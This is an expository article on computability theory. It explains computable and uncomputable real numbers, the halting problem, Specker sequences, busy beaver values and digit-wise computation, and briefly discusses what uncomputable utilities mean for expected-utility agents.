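# Approximating Uncomputable Real Numbers, and What It Means for Agents with Uncomputable Utilities or Probabilities

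## What it means to compute or approximate a real number

A real number is a point on the number line. Some real numbers are fractions, such as 3/4. Others, such as √2 and π, have decimal expansions that never end or repeat, so people calculate with approximations of them. Computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what programs can and cannot do, classifies real numbers by how well a program can approximate them. A real number is computable if a program can produce a fraction within any requested distance of it. Most real numbers are uncomputable. For some of these, a program can still print an endless sequence of fractions that converges to the number, but no program can determine in general how close the latest fraction is.

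In decision theory, the study of rational choice, the standard theory ranks an agent's options by real numbers. If those numbers are uncomputable, an agent that can only run programs may be unable to follow the theory, which raises the question of what it can do instead. Most of the tools for answering this question go back to *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936), which defined computable numbers using an idealised machine.

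### Programs that halt

A program here is a finite text in some fixed programming language, run on a machine that never runs out of memory. It halts if it finishes after finitely many steps. It is easy to see that a one-line program that prints 7 halts and that a program whose only instruction is to start again does not. For other programs, it is hard to tell from the text. For example, a program could go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Each test is finite arithmetic and the whole program fits in a dozen lines, but it halts only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false.

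The halting problem is the question, for an arbitrary program and an arbitrary input, whether the program halts on that input. No program answers it correctly in every case. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof in a paragraph. Suppose some program H did the job, so that for any program p and input x, H halts with a correct "yes" or "no". A program is a text, so one program can serve as the input of another, or of itself. Now write a program q that takes a program p as its input and does the following:

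1. Run H to find out whether p halts on input p.
2. If the answer is yes, go into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is no, halt.

So q halts on input p exactly if p does not halt on input p. If we run q on its own text, it halts exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction. Every part of q except the call to H can be programmed, so H cannot exist. The result also holds for programs that take no input, because we can write any input into the program's text.

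Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Turing. Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not occur in his paper and that his machines, which are designed to print digits forever, have no provision for stopping. Turing proved that no machine can decide whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol, a problem computably equivalent to the halting problem. The self-referential argument above appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" appears in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

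The theorem rules out a single program that correctly determines, for every program p, whether p halts. For any particular p, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. If p halts, we can confirm this by running it until it does. But no program can compute, from the text of any given p, a number of steps after which p will never halt if it is still running. If one could, we could run p for that many steps and see whether it had halted, which would solve the halting problem.

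If we run infinitely many programs one after another to see which halt, a program that never halts will keep the next from starting. Dovetailing avoids this by listing all programs as p_1, p_2, p_3, ..., ordered by length and then alphabetically, and running each of the first s programs for s steps at stage s. Every stage is finite, and a program p_k that halts after t steps joins the list of halted programs at stage k or stage t, whichever is later. For example, if p_1 halts after 4 steps, p_2 never halts, and p_3 halts after 2 steps, then p_3 joins the list at stage 3, p_1 joins at stage 4, and p_2 never joins. Every program on the list has halted, but a program's absence at any given stage is not enough to show that it will never halt.

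### Computable real numbers

A real number x is computable if there is a single program that, given any n, halts and outputs a fraction within 2^-n of x. The same program must work for every n, because for any particular n, some fraction lies within 2^-n of x, and some program prints that fraction, whether or not x is computable.

Interval halving provides such a program for √2. The number lies between 1 and 2. Take the midpoint of the interval and square it. If the square is below 2, then √2 lies in the upper half; if it is above 2, in the lower half. (It never equals 2, because √2 is not a fraction.) Keep the right half and repeat. The only test in the procedure is a comparison between two fractions, which always finishes. To get within 2^-10, or 1/1024, ten rounds suffice:

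| Round | Midpoint | Its square (rounded) | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.2500 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.5625 | 1.25 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.375 | 1.8906 | 1.375 to 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.4375 | 2.0664 | 1.375 to 1.4375 |
| 5 | 1.40625 | 1.9775 | 1.40625 to 1.4375 |
| 6 | 1.421875 | 2.0217 | 1.40625 to 1.421875 |
| 7 | 1.4140625 | 1.9996 | 1.4140625 to 1.421875 |
| 8 | 1.41796875 | 2.0106 | 1.4140625 to 1.41796875 |
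| 9 | 1.416015625 | 2.0051 | 1.4140625 to 1.416015625 |
| 10 | 1.4150390625 | 2.0023 | 1.4140625 to 1.4150390625 |

The last interval is 1/1024 wide and contains √2, so its left end, 1.4140625 or 181/128, is close enough. For any n, the program does n rounds and returns the left end. Most numbers that people have used are computable in this sense. Calude (2000), in *Real Numbers*, lists as computable all algebraic numbers (the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients), π, e and the logarithm of 3 to base 2, and adds that all real numbers in common use in numerical analysis and the natural sciences are computable too.

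### Sequences, and how fast they converge

A sequence of rationals a_1, a_2, a_3, ... is computable if some program, given any n, outputs a_n and halts. The sequence converges to x if, for every n, all its terms from some point on lie within 2^-n of x. A modulus of convergence is a function g such that, for every n, all terms from number g(n) on lie within 2^-n of the limit. Every convergent sequence has many moduli, since any function larger than a modulus is also one. The sequence has a computable rate of convergence if a program can compute at least one of its moduli.

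Turing used π as an example, with the series 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + ...). Let a_n be the sum of the first n terms. The terms shrink and alternate in sign, so the partial sums fall alternately above and below π, and the error is never more than the size of the first term left out, which is 4/(2n + 1). That is less than 2^-j when n is at least 2^(j+1), so g(j) = 2^(j+1) is a modulus, and it is very easy to compute. A sequence with a computable modulus can still converge slowly. To come within 2^-10 of π, g gives 2,048 terms, whereas halving came that close to √2 in ten rounds.

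If a computable sequence converges at a computable rate, its limit is a computable real, because a program given n can compute the modulus g(n) and return the term with that index. Turing stated this in 1936. The converse also holds, because the outputs of a program for a computable real form a computable sequence with modulus g(n) = n. Calude therefore defines a computable real as the limit of a computable sequence that converges at a computable rate.

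A computable sequence with no computable rate of convergence can still have a computable limit. Calude reports a theorem that every computable real, even 0, is the limit of some such sequence. A real number is uncomputable when no computable sequence converges to it at a computable rate. For most uncomputable numbers, no computable sequence converges to them at all.

### Why almost all real numbers are out of reach

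The last claim follows from a counting argument. Programs are finite texts over a finite alphabet, so one can list them all as p_1, p_2, p_3 and so on. Each program generates at most one sequence of fractions, and each sequence has at most one limit, so one can also list all the real numbers that are limits of computable sequences as r_1, r_2, r_3 and so on. This list includes all the computable reals.

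For any length ε > 0, we can cover r_1 with an interval of length ε/2, r_2 with one of length ε/4, r_3 with one of length ε/8, and so on. Together the intervals cover every number on the list, and their lengths add up to ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the listed numbers have total length zero, and a point chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being one of them. In this sense, almost all real numbers are neither computable nor the limit of any sequence of fractions that a program can print.

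The computable numbers can be listed, but Turing showed that no program can produce the list. Such a program would have to separate the machines that print digits forever from those that eventually stop printing, and he proved that no machine can do this for all machines. This resolves an apparent paradox that Turing himself considered. If the listed numbers are written in binary, a new number whose n-th digit differs from the n-th digit of the n-th number cannot be on the list. This construction doesn't compute the new number, because it relies on a list that no program can produce. Turing's proof also yields a specific uncomputable number, whose n-th digit is 1 if the n-th machine prints digits forever and 0 if it does not. Turing allowed that, as far as anyone then knew, it might be possible to calculate any given quantity of these digits, "but not by a uniform process". Each method would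 eventually stop yielding digits, and a new one would be needed.

### Three ways of getting a number

Saying that a program "gets" a number can mean any of three things. The most useful is that, for any given n, the program halts with a fraction within 2^-n of the number. This is the definition of a computable real given above, and Hamkins and Nenu note that it is the standard one today.

In digit-wise computation, the program takes n as input and halts with the correct n-th digit. Turing's own definition was of this kind. A close approximation does not always determine the next digit. For example, ten halvings of the interval from 1 to 2 place √2 between 1.4140625 and 1.4150390625, which settles the digits 1.41 but not whether the next is 4 or 5. The two definitions cover the same real numbers, although a program of one kind is not always a workable substitute for a program of the other.

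The weakest claim is that the program prints fractions that converge to the number, with no bound on the error at any point. A number that some program approaches in this way is limit-computable. The user may learn little from the output. For example, let p be a program that takes no input, and let a_s be 1 if p halts within s steps and 0 otherwise. This sequence is computable, changes at most once, and converges to 1 if p halts and to 0 if it does not. The limit is a whole number, so it is computable. Yet someone who has seen only zeros has in general no way to tell whether a 1 is still to come, because a method that worked for every p would solve the halting problem. Each p has a computable modulus (a constant function will do), but no program finds one from the text of p for every p. A single number that no computable sequence approaches at a computable rate has to encode the answers to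 infinitely many such questions. The logician Ernst Specker in effect did this when he constructed the first example of such a number.

### Expected utility

An agent is anything that can deliberate and act. Expected utility theory assigns each possible outcome of an act a real number, its utility, which measures how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of the act is the average of these utilities, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to that outcome: EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o). The rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the chance of rain is 0.6. A walker who takes an umbrella gets utility 5 whatever the weather, and one who leaves it at home gets 0 in rain and 10 otherwise. Taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0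 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. These numbers are all fractions and are easy to compare, but the theory does not require fractions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern measured the utility of an outcome that lies between a worse one, with utility 0, and a better one, with utility 1. Its utility is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the better one with probability p and the worse one otherwise. This p may be any real number from 0 to 1, computable or not. The theory's advice depends on which of two such numbers is larger. A program that has only approximations to them can tell which is larger once the errors are small enough compared with the gap between the numbers, but if the approximations come without a computable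 rate of convergence, it may have no way to find out when the errors are that small.

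## Sequences that converge with no computable rate

The standard example of a sequence that converges with no computable rate is a Specker sequence, which is an increasing, bounded, computable sequence of rationals whose limit is not a computable real. One way to build such a sequence is to dovetail all programs and add 2^(-n) to a running total when the nth program halts.

### A running total of the programs that halt

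Let p_1, p_2, p_3, ... be the list of all programs that take no input. Give p_1 the weight 1/2, p_2 the weight 1/4, and in general p_i the weight 2^-i. At stage s, run each of the first s programs for s steps and add up the weights of those that halt. The total is q_s:

q_s = the sum of 2^-i over all i ≤ s such that p_i halts within s steps.

Stage s takes at most s × s steps of simulation, so the sequence is computable. It never decreases, because a program that halts within s steps also halts within s + 1 steps. It never exceeds 1, because the weights (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) add up to 1. The sequence therefore has a limit, α, by the monotone convergence theorem of ordinary analysis. This limit is the sum of the weights of all the programs that ever halt.

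"Increasing" here allows consecutive terms to be equal. For a strictly increasing sequence, we can use q_s − 2^-s, which has the same limit. A variant in nLab's *Specker sequence* runs program i for only about s − i steps at stage s, which delays some additions but does not change α.

For an invented example, suppose that program 1 halts at step 3, program 4 at step 5, program 3 at step 10 and program 5 at step 1,000,000, and that program 2 never halts. Leave out all programs from p_6 on. The total then develops as follows:

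| Stage s | Event | q_s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | none | 0 |
| 3 | p_1 halts and adds 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | p_4 halts and adds 1/16 | 0.5625 |
| 10 | p_3 halts and adds 1/8 | 0.6875 |
| 11 to 999,999 | none | 0.6875 |
| 1,000,000 | p_5 halts and adds 1/32 | 0.71875 |
| all later stages | none | 0.71875 |

At stage 10, p_2 and p_5 are still running, so the final total could be 0.6875 (if neither halts), 0.71875 (if only p_5 does), 0.9375 (if only p_2 does) or 0.96875 (if both do). The same four values are still possible at stage 999,999, although someone watching the total has seen the same value for almost a million stages and might well conclude that it is final. The total reaches its final value at stage 1,000,000, but the watcher cannot tell this from the output, since p_2 is still running and would add 1/4 if it halted.

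The watcher could learn more by studying the code of p_2. If it were a plain endless loop, the watcher could rule out the two larger values, but no method can identify every program that runs forever.

### Why no program can compute the rate

Suppose that a program could compute a modulus g for this sequence, so that from stage g(n) on, the total always lies within 2^-n of α. Then the following procedure would decide whether any given p_i halts:

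1. Compute g(i + 1), and let s be the larger of i and g(i + 1).
2. Run p_i for s steps.
3. If it has halted, answer "yes". Otherwise answer "no".

A "yes" is clearly correct. Suppose the procedure answers "no" but p_i halts later. Then 2^-i is part of α but not yet part of q_s, so q_s is at least 2^-i too small. But s is at least g(i + 1), so q_s is at most 2^-(i+1) too small, which is a contradiction. A "no" is therefore correct too. Since no program solves the halting problem, no program computes a modulus for q_s.

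In the example, the procedure needs g(3) to decide whether p_2 halts. The total is within 1/8 of its final value from stage 10 onward, so g(3) can be 10. Since p_2 has not halted by step 10, it never will. To decide whether p_5 halts, the procedure needs g(6), the stage from which the total is within 1/64 of its final value. The total is 1/32 short until stage 1,000,000, so g(6) must be at least 1,000,000, and p_5 halts within that many steps. We know these values of g only because we chose the halting times.

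### Why the limit is not computable

The argument so far covers only one sequence, so it leaves open whether another program approximates α at a computable rate, which would make α a computable real. A lemma rules this out: if an increasing computable sequence has a computable limit, it has a computable modulus. *Nearly Computable Real Numbers* (Hertling and Janicki, 2023) proves the lemma for sequences of real numbers. The proof for fractions is a little shorter.

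Suppose that α is computable, so that a program can produce a fraction within any requested distance of it. We can then compute g(n) in two steps:

1. Obtain a fraction b within 2^-(n+2) of α.
2. Compute q_1, q_2, q_3, ... until a term is at least b − 2^-(n+1), and let g(n) be its index.

The search always ends because the terms come arbitrarily close to α, and α is at least b − 2^-(n+2), which is above the target. The term it finds is at most 2^-(n+1) below b, and α is at most 2^-(n+2) above b, so the term is less than 2^-n below α. All later terms lie between this term and α, so they are at least as close.

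In the example, take n = 6 and suppose that the program for α returns b = 0.72, which is within 1/256 of 0.71875. The target is 0.72 − 1/128, or about 0.712. The total stays at 0.6875 from stage 10 until stage 1,000,000. This is below the target, so the search continues until stage 1,000,000. Someone with a good approximation of the limit can therefore tell that the total still has to rise, however long it has stayed the same.

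If α were computable, q_s would have a computable modulus, but we have just seen that it has none. So α is not computable, and therefore no computable sequence that converges to α has a computable rate of convergence.

Computing α and solving the halting problem are equally hard, as Brattka notes in *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016). Anyone who could get arbitrarily good approximations of α could find a modulus by the search above and use it to decide which programs halt. Conversely, anyone who knew which of the first n programs halt could add up their weights and get within 2^-n of α, because the weights of the remaining programs add up to 2^-n. The binary digits of α also show which programs halt, since the n-th digit is 1 if p_n halts and 0 if it does not.

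### How fast a modulus must grow

No computable function exceeds the modulus everywhere, however fast it grows, because such a function would itself be a computable modulus. A computable function cannot exceed the modulus from some n on either, because correcting its finitely many earlier values would also give a computable modulus.

The function g grows this fast because some programs on the list halt very late. The decision procedure above shows that if p_i halts at all, it halts within i or g(i + 1) steps, whichever is larger. So if p_i halts after more than i steps, g(i + 1) must be at least as large as the number of steps p_i takes.

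In 1962 Tibor Radó introduced a standard way to measure how slow such programs can be. He considered Turing machines that work on an endless tape of squares, each of which holds a 0 or a 1. At each step, the machine reads one square. Based on that symbol and its current state, it writes a symbol, moves one square left or right, and then either enters one of its n states or halts. The busy beaver function S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts when started on a tape of zeros. There are finitely many machines with n states, so S(n) is a definite whole number. But no program can compute S(n) for every n, because we could then decide whether any n-state machine halts from a tape of zeros by running it for S(n) steps, and no program can decide this for every machine.

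Mathematicians have so far proved five values: S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21, S(4) = 107 and S(5) = 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves the last of these. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The hard part was showing that no five-state machine runs longer and still halts. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever do it. An online collaboration called bbchallenge completed the proof in 2024 using Coq, a program that checks formal proofs.

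The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. It handles most of them with "deciders", programs that each recognise a large family of machines that halt or never halt. The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs that they never halt. One of these behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters an infinite loop, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine step by step.

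Nobody knows S(6). The best lower bounds are written as towers of tens, where a tower of three tens is 10 to the power of 10^10. The record in 2022 was a tower of about fifteen tens. Quanta Magazine (2025) explained that this number has more digits than there are atoms in the universe. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, mxdys proved a far larger bound in June 2025. It is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of the second tower is a tower of about eight tens. On 30 October 2026, 1,303 six-state machines were still undecided, or 608 if equivalent machines count as one. Whether one of the six-state machines, Antihydra, ever halts depends on a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple rule for turning one whole number into the next.

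As with Turing's uncomputable digits, each further value of S may need a new method. Blanchard's group also describes the limits of existing methods of proof. A 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so finding S(25) is at least as hard as settling the conjecture. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics. If these axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem this cannot be proved from the axioms, so the value of S(748) cannot be either. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a 493-state machine that does the same for a stronger set of axioms.

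The same limit applies to q_s. Some program p_i on the list p_1, p_2, p_3, ... searches for a contradiction in the usual axioms. If the axioms proved that q_s is within 2^-(i+1) of α from some particular stage on, they could also prove that the search never succeeds, by simulating p_i for finitely many steps. So if the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that bound for any stage.

### A slow sequence whose limit is 0

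No computable sequence converges to α at a computable rate. In other cases, a computable sequence has no computable rate of convergence, but another computable sequence converges to the same number at a computable rate. One example is the sequence z_s, defined by running the first s programs for s steps each. If any of them halts at exactly step s, then z_s = 2^-i, where i is the smallest index of such a program. Otherwise, z_s = 0. With the invented halting times from before, z_3 = 1/2, z_5 = 1/16, z_10 = 1/8, z_1,000,000 = 1/32, and all other terms are 0.

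This sequence converges to 0. Only the programs p_1 to p_n can produce a term as large as 2^-n, and each of them halts at most once. After the last of these halts, every term is smaller than 2^-n.

But the sequence has no computable modulus, even though its limit, 0, is computable. Suppose g were a computable modulus. If p_i halts at some step t, and t is at least i, then z_t is at least 2^-i. Every term from stage g(i + 1) onward is smaller than 2^-i, so t must be smaller than g(i + 1). Running p_i for i or g(i + 1) steps, whichever is larger, would therefore decide whether it halts, and no program can do that for every i.

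The lemma about increasing sequences does not apply to z_s because its terms go up and down. In an increasing sequence, each term is at least as close to the limit as the one before it, but in the example z_4 equals the limit and z_5 is 1/16 away from it.

Leaving out terms can also repair z_s. An algorithm can search for a stage at which the term is at most 1/2, then for a later stage at which it is at most 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. Each search ends, and the selected terms converge to 0 at a computable rate. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Specker sequence* points out that no selection of terms does the same for a Specker sequence, because none of its subsequences converges to a computable real.

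A computable sequence that converges with no computable rate can still have a computable limit, unless the sequence is monotone, meaning that it never falls or never rises.

### Specker's paper and the least upper bound

Turing observed, without proof, that a bounded increasing computable sequence can have an uncomputable limit. Brattka credits the first rigorous proof to Specker (1949), in *Nicht konstruktiv beweisbare Sätze der Analysis* ("Theorems of analysis that have no constructive proof"). Specker started from the monotone convergence theorem. He understood a constructive proof of the theorem to include a procedure for obtaining a modulus from the sequence, so he looked for a sequence with no computable modulus.

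Specker's first theorem uses essentially the sum q_s. Instead of programs that may or may not halt, he used a search for each number k, and added 2^-k to the total once the k-th search succeeded. Stephen Kleene had proved that for suitable searches, no program can decide in every case whether the search ever succeeds. *Degree-Theoretic Aspects of Computably Enumerable Reals* (Calude, Coles and colleagues, 1998) describes this as coding the halting problem into a sequence of rationals. Specker generated the sequence using only primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. So even a program this simple can generate a sequence whose rate of convergence no program can compute.

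To show that the limit can be uncomputable, Specker used a different sum, written in base 6. The digit in place k is 5 if the k-th search ever succeeds and 0 if it does not. All the digits after place k together add at most one unit of that place. So once we subtract the earlier digits, the remainder is either between 0 and 1 units or between 5 and 6 units. An approximation with an error of less than one unit distinguishes these cases, since it is below 3 in the first and above 3 in the second. If a program could approximate the limit to any requested precision, it could work out the digits one after another and determine whether each search ever succeeds. This proof does not need the lemma about increasing sequences.

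Specker's result also shows that the least upper bound principle fails if the computable reals are the only numbers. The principle is that every nonempty set of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The set of all terms q_s has computable upper bounds, such as 1. Any computable upper bound u is at least α, and since α is not computable, u is strictly larger than α. Some fraction lies between α and u, and this fraction is a smaller computable upper bound. The set therefore has no least computable upper bound.

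The interpretation of this depends on which numbers one accepts. In classical mathematics, α exists, and Specker's theorem shows that a very simple sequence can have a limit that is very hard to compute. In Russian constructivism, a school of mathematics in which all real numbers are computable, a Specker sequence has no least upper bound, according to nLab, so the principle is false.

Some other theorems about limits and existence do carry over to the computable reals. Brattka gives the example of the intermediate value theorem. If a computable function on the interval from 0 to 1 is negative at one end and positive at the other, then it is zero at some computable point, although no single program can find such a point for every function of this kind. Specker discussed nested intervals, in which a program prints a sequence of intervals with fractions as endpoints, each inside the one before.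 Some computable real always lies in all of them. If the widths do not shrink to 0, some fraction lies in all the intervals. If they do, a program can approximate the common point to within 2^-n by waiting for an interval narrower than 2^-n and returning its left end, so the widths give a computable rate of convergence. The terms q_s can serve as the left ends of intervals around α, but no program can print right ends that also converge to α.

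## Computing a number digit by digit

A program computes a number digit-wise if, given any n, it halts with the correct n-th digit. This definition follows the way people normally write numbers, as strings of digits. For simplicity, suppose the digits are binary and the number x is strictly between 0 and 1. If x is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, it has two binary expansions, one that ends in zeros and one that ends in ones. For example, 1/2 is both 0.1000... and 0.0111..., just as 1 is both 1.000... and 0.999... in decimals. Every other x has exactly one expansion. When there are two, the program may use either but must not mix them.

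### Digits, approximations and comparisons

For any single number x, the following conditions are equivalent:

- Some program, given n, halts with a fraction within 2^-n of x (so x is a computable real).
- Some program, given n, halts with the n-th digit of x.
- Some program, given a fraction q, halts and correctly answers whether q is less than x.

If a program can compare x with any fraction, it can compute the binary digits of x by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1. In each round, if the midpoint is less than x, the next digit is 1 and the program keeps the upper half. Otherwise, the next digit is 0 and it keeps the lower half. If x equals a midpoint, that round gives a 0 and all later rounds give a 1, which produces one of the two binary expansions of x.

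Digits in turn give approximations, because the first n digits, read as a fraction, fall short of x by at most 2^-n.

Getting from approximations to digits is harder. To know the first n digits of a number x, we need to know which two neighbouring multiples of 2^-n it lies between. A program can narrow the interval of possible values until it contains no such multiple. If x has no terminating expansion, it is not a multiple of 2^-n, so this search eventually ends. The same method works in decimals. After ten rounds of halving, the third decimal of √2 could still be 4 or 5. The eleventh round leaves only the numbers from 1.4140625 to 1.41455078125, so the third decimal is 4.

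If x has a terminating expansion, the search fails from some n on, because every interval around x contains x. But in that case a program can print the digits without using the approximations. If x is 5/8, for example, it can print 101 and then zeros forever. So a program that computes the digits exists in either case.

A similar argument leads from approximations of x to comparisons with a fraction q, but the two cases are now that x is irrational or that x is a fraction. If x is irrational, it differs from q, so a program can wait until its approximation is farther from q than the possible error. If x is a fraction, a program can compare the two fractions directly. The cases differ from before because of numbers like 1/3, whose binary expansion, 0.010101..., does not terminate. Waiting always yields the next digit of 1/3, but if x is 1/3, a program that waits to find out whether 1/3 is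 less than x will wait forever.

This proof shows that a suitable program exists, but not which one it is. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem. A Correction*, Turing noted that such a proof uses the principle of excluded middle, here the assumption that x either has a terminating expansion or does not. His example was Euler's constant γ, about 0.577, which is the sum of the terms 1/k − ln(1 + 1/k) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Periods And Real Numbers* (2022) gives a bound of 1/(2N) on the error after N terms, so γ is computable with an explicit rate of convergence. But when Turing wrote, nobody knew whether γ is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2. If it is not, the program that waits will print all its digits. If it is, that program will get stuck at some digit, but a program that prints a certain finite string followed by zeros will work. Turing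 could therefore prove that some machine prints the digits of γ, but he could not describe a particular machine and prove that it prints them.

The division into cases can be carried out in RCA_0, a weak system of axioms that corresponds roughly to computable mathematics. *More conservativity for weak Kőnig's lemma* (2024) works in RCA_0 and uses a split into fractions and irrational numbers to show that every real number from 0 to 1 has a binary expansion.

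### Why no single program can do the conversion

There is no universal converter, a program that takes any program for approximating a number and prints the number's digits. To see why, let p be a program that takes no input, and define a number x_p by its approximations. If p has not halted within n steps, the n-th approximation is 1/2. If p halts at step t and prints 0, all approximations from the t-th on are 1/2 − 2^-(t+1). If it prints 1, they are 1/2 + 2^-(t+1). If it prints anything else, they stay at 1/2.

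The n-th approximation is within 2^-n of x_p, because a program that halts after step n changes the number by less than 2^-n. If p halts at step 3, for instance, x_p is either 7/16, whose first digit is 0 in both of its expansions, or 9/16, whose first digit is 1 in both. In general, if p prints 0 or 1, the first digit of x_p must be the digit p prints. If p never halts, either digit is correct.

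Suppose that a universal converter C existed. We could then write a program r that takes a program p as its input and does the following:

1. Write down a program p* that takes no input and runs p on p's own text.
2. Use C to find the first digit of x_p*.
3. Print the other digit and halt.

When r runs on its own text, it halts and prints some digit d, because C always produces a digit. The program r* does the same computation, so it also halts and prints d. The first digit of x_r* must then be d. But r prints the opposite of that digit, which is a contradiction, so C cannot exist.

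The number must be able to move both up and down from 1/2. If it could only move down, 0 would always be a correct first digit, because 1/2 can be written as 0.0111... in binary. For each later place n, the converter could print 1 if p has not halted within n − 2 steps and 0 if it has. This gives 0.0111... if p never halts and 0.0111, or 7/16, if p halts at step 3. If the number could only move up, the converter could start with 1, because 1/2 can also be written as 0.1000... in binary. Movement in one direction is enough only if a convention rules out one of these two expansions.

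Another argument does not rely on halting. When a converter that reads approximations one at a time prints its first digit, it has read only finitely many of them. If they were all 1/2, the number could still be slightly smaller or slightly larger, so either digit could be wrong. *Real Computation with Least Discrete Advice* (2008) uses this argument, which applies even if the approximations come from a measuring instrument. The argument about r is still needed for a converter that receives a program, because it could also study the program's text.

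The same paper examines how much extra information would make the conversion possible. Knowing the n-th digit is enough to compute the first n digits, with n fixed in advance. For example, if the second digit is 0, then x lies either between 0 and 1/4 or between 1/2 and 3/4. The gap between these intervals is 1/4 wide, so an approximation with an error below 1/8 shows which interval contains x, and therefore what the first digit is. No hint chosen from a finite list is enough for the infinite expansion.

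A program can keep every candidate expansion instead of committing to one. *A recursion theoretic foundation of computation over real numbers* (2020) describes an algorithm that turns approximations of a number into a tree of digit strings whose infinite branches are exactly the number's expansions. While p runs, the tree for x_p has one branch that begins 0111... and another that begins 1000.... If p halts after printing 0 or 1, every branch with the wrong first digit eventually stops growing. If p never halts, both branches go on forever. The program can extend the tree at every stage, but in general it cannot determine which first digit will survive.

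The three conditions are equivalent for a single number but not for a list of numbers that one program must handle. Specker found a related difference in 1949, as Avigad and Brattka recount in *Computability and analysis* (2012). Programs that use only primitive recursive functions can approximate some numbers whose digits they can't compute, and can compute the digits of some numbers that they can't compare with every fraction. Raphael Robinson pointed out that the three classes of numbers are the same when any program is allowed, and Andrzej Mostowski then proved that the corresponding classes of computable sequences differ.

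One program can approximate x_p for every p, but no single program can compute the digits of x_p for every p. Comparing numbers can be harder than computing their digits. For example, let the n-th decimal digit of y_p be 3 if p has not halted within n steps and 4 if it has. One program can compute these digits for every p, but y_p is greater than 1/3 exactly when p halts, so no program can compare every y_p with 1/3.

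### Adding 0.333... and 0.666...

Digits also cause trouble in ordinary arithmetic. Suppose one program prints 0.333..., another prints 0.666..., and a third reads their output and has to print the decimal digits of the sum, starting with the digit before the decimal point. When the third program has read three decimals of each number, the sum could still be anything from 0.999 to 1.001. If the second number continues with sixes, the sum is below 1 and has to begin with 0 when the next decimal of the first number is 2, but it is above 1 and has to begin with 1 when that decimal is 4.

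Reading more digits does not help while the pattern continues, because the first k decimals of each number only guarantee that the sum is within 10^-k of 1. If the pattern never breaks, the sum is exactly 1, and both 0.999... and 1.000... are correct, but the adding program can never safely print the first digit of either.

*Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) describes a sum whose units digit depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. It concludes that decimal expansions are a poor definition of real numbers in constructive mathematics, because the sum of two numbers defined this way need not have a decimal expansion.

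Addition is easy if the programs supply approximations instead of digits. Adding fractions that are within 2^-(n+1) of each number gives a result within 2^-n of the sum. An expected utility is a sum of products, so if there are finitely many outcomes and the probabilities and utilities are computable, a program can approximate it to any precision, though it could get stuck on the first digit if it had to output digits.

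### Turing's correction and signed digits

In his 1936 paper, Turing described a number as computable if a machine can write down its decimal. His formal definition used binary. A machine prints an endless sequence of zeros and ones, which are read as the digits after a binary point, and a number is computable if it differs by a whole number from a number printed this way. The definition by approximation is older. Avigad and Brattka report that around 1912, before there was an exact notion of a program, Émile Borel called a number computable if one can obtain a fraction within 1/n of it for any given n. He also argued that decimal expansions have no special theoretical value.

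Turing discussed the problem with digits in his 1937 correction. He considered a rule that gives, for each n, two fractions less than 2^-n apart, with each pair strictly inside the pair before. There is always a number that lies between the two fractions in every pair and is computable by his 1936 definition. But no general method turns the rule into a machine that prints the number's digits. Turing's counterexample is a number that equals 1/2 if a given machine never prints a 0, and 1/2 − 2^-(m+3) if the machine first prints a 0 at step m. If terminating expansions have to end in zeros, the first digit is 1 exactly if the machine never prints a 0, and Turing had already proved that no machine can decide this in every case. He stated the convention about zeros, which he needed because his number is never above 1/2.

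The problem comes from how ordinary digits divide the number line. A first binary digit of 0 covers the numbers from 0 to 1/2, and a first digit of 1 covers those from 1/2 to 1. The two intervals share only the point 1/2, and for a number near that point, an approximation may not show which digit is correct, however small its positive error. Turing solved this by using intervals that overlap, an idea he credited to the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. He kept the zeros and ones but gave them new values. Apart from some digits at the start that encode a whole number, a 1 in place r adds (2/3)^r and a 0 subtracts (2/3)^r.

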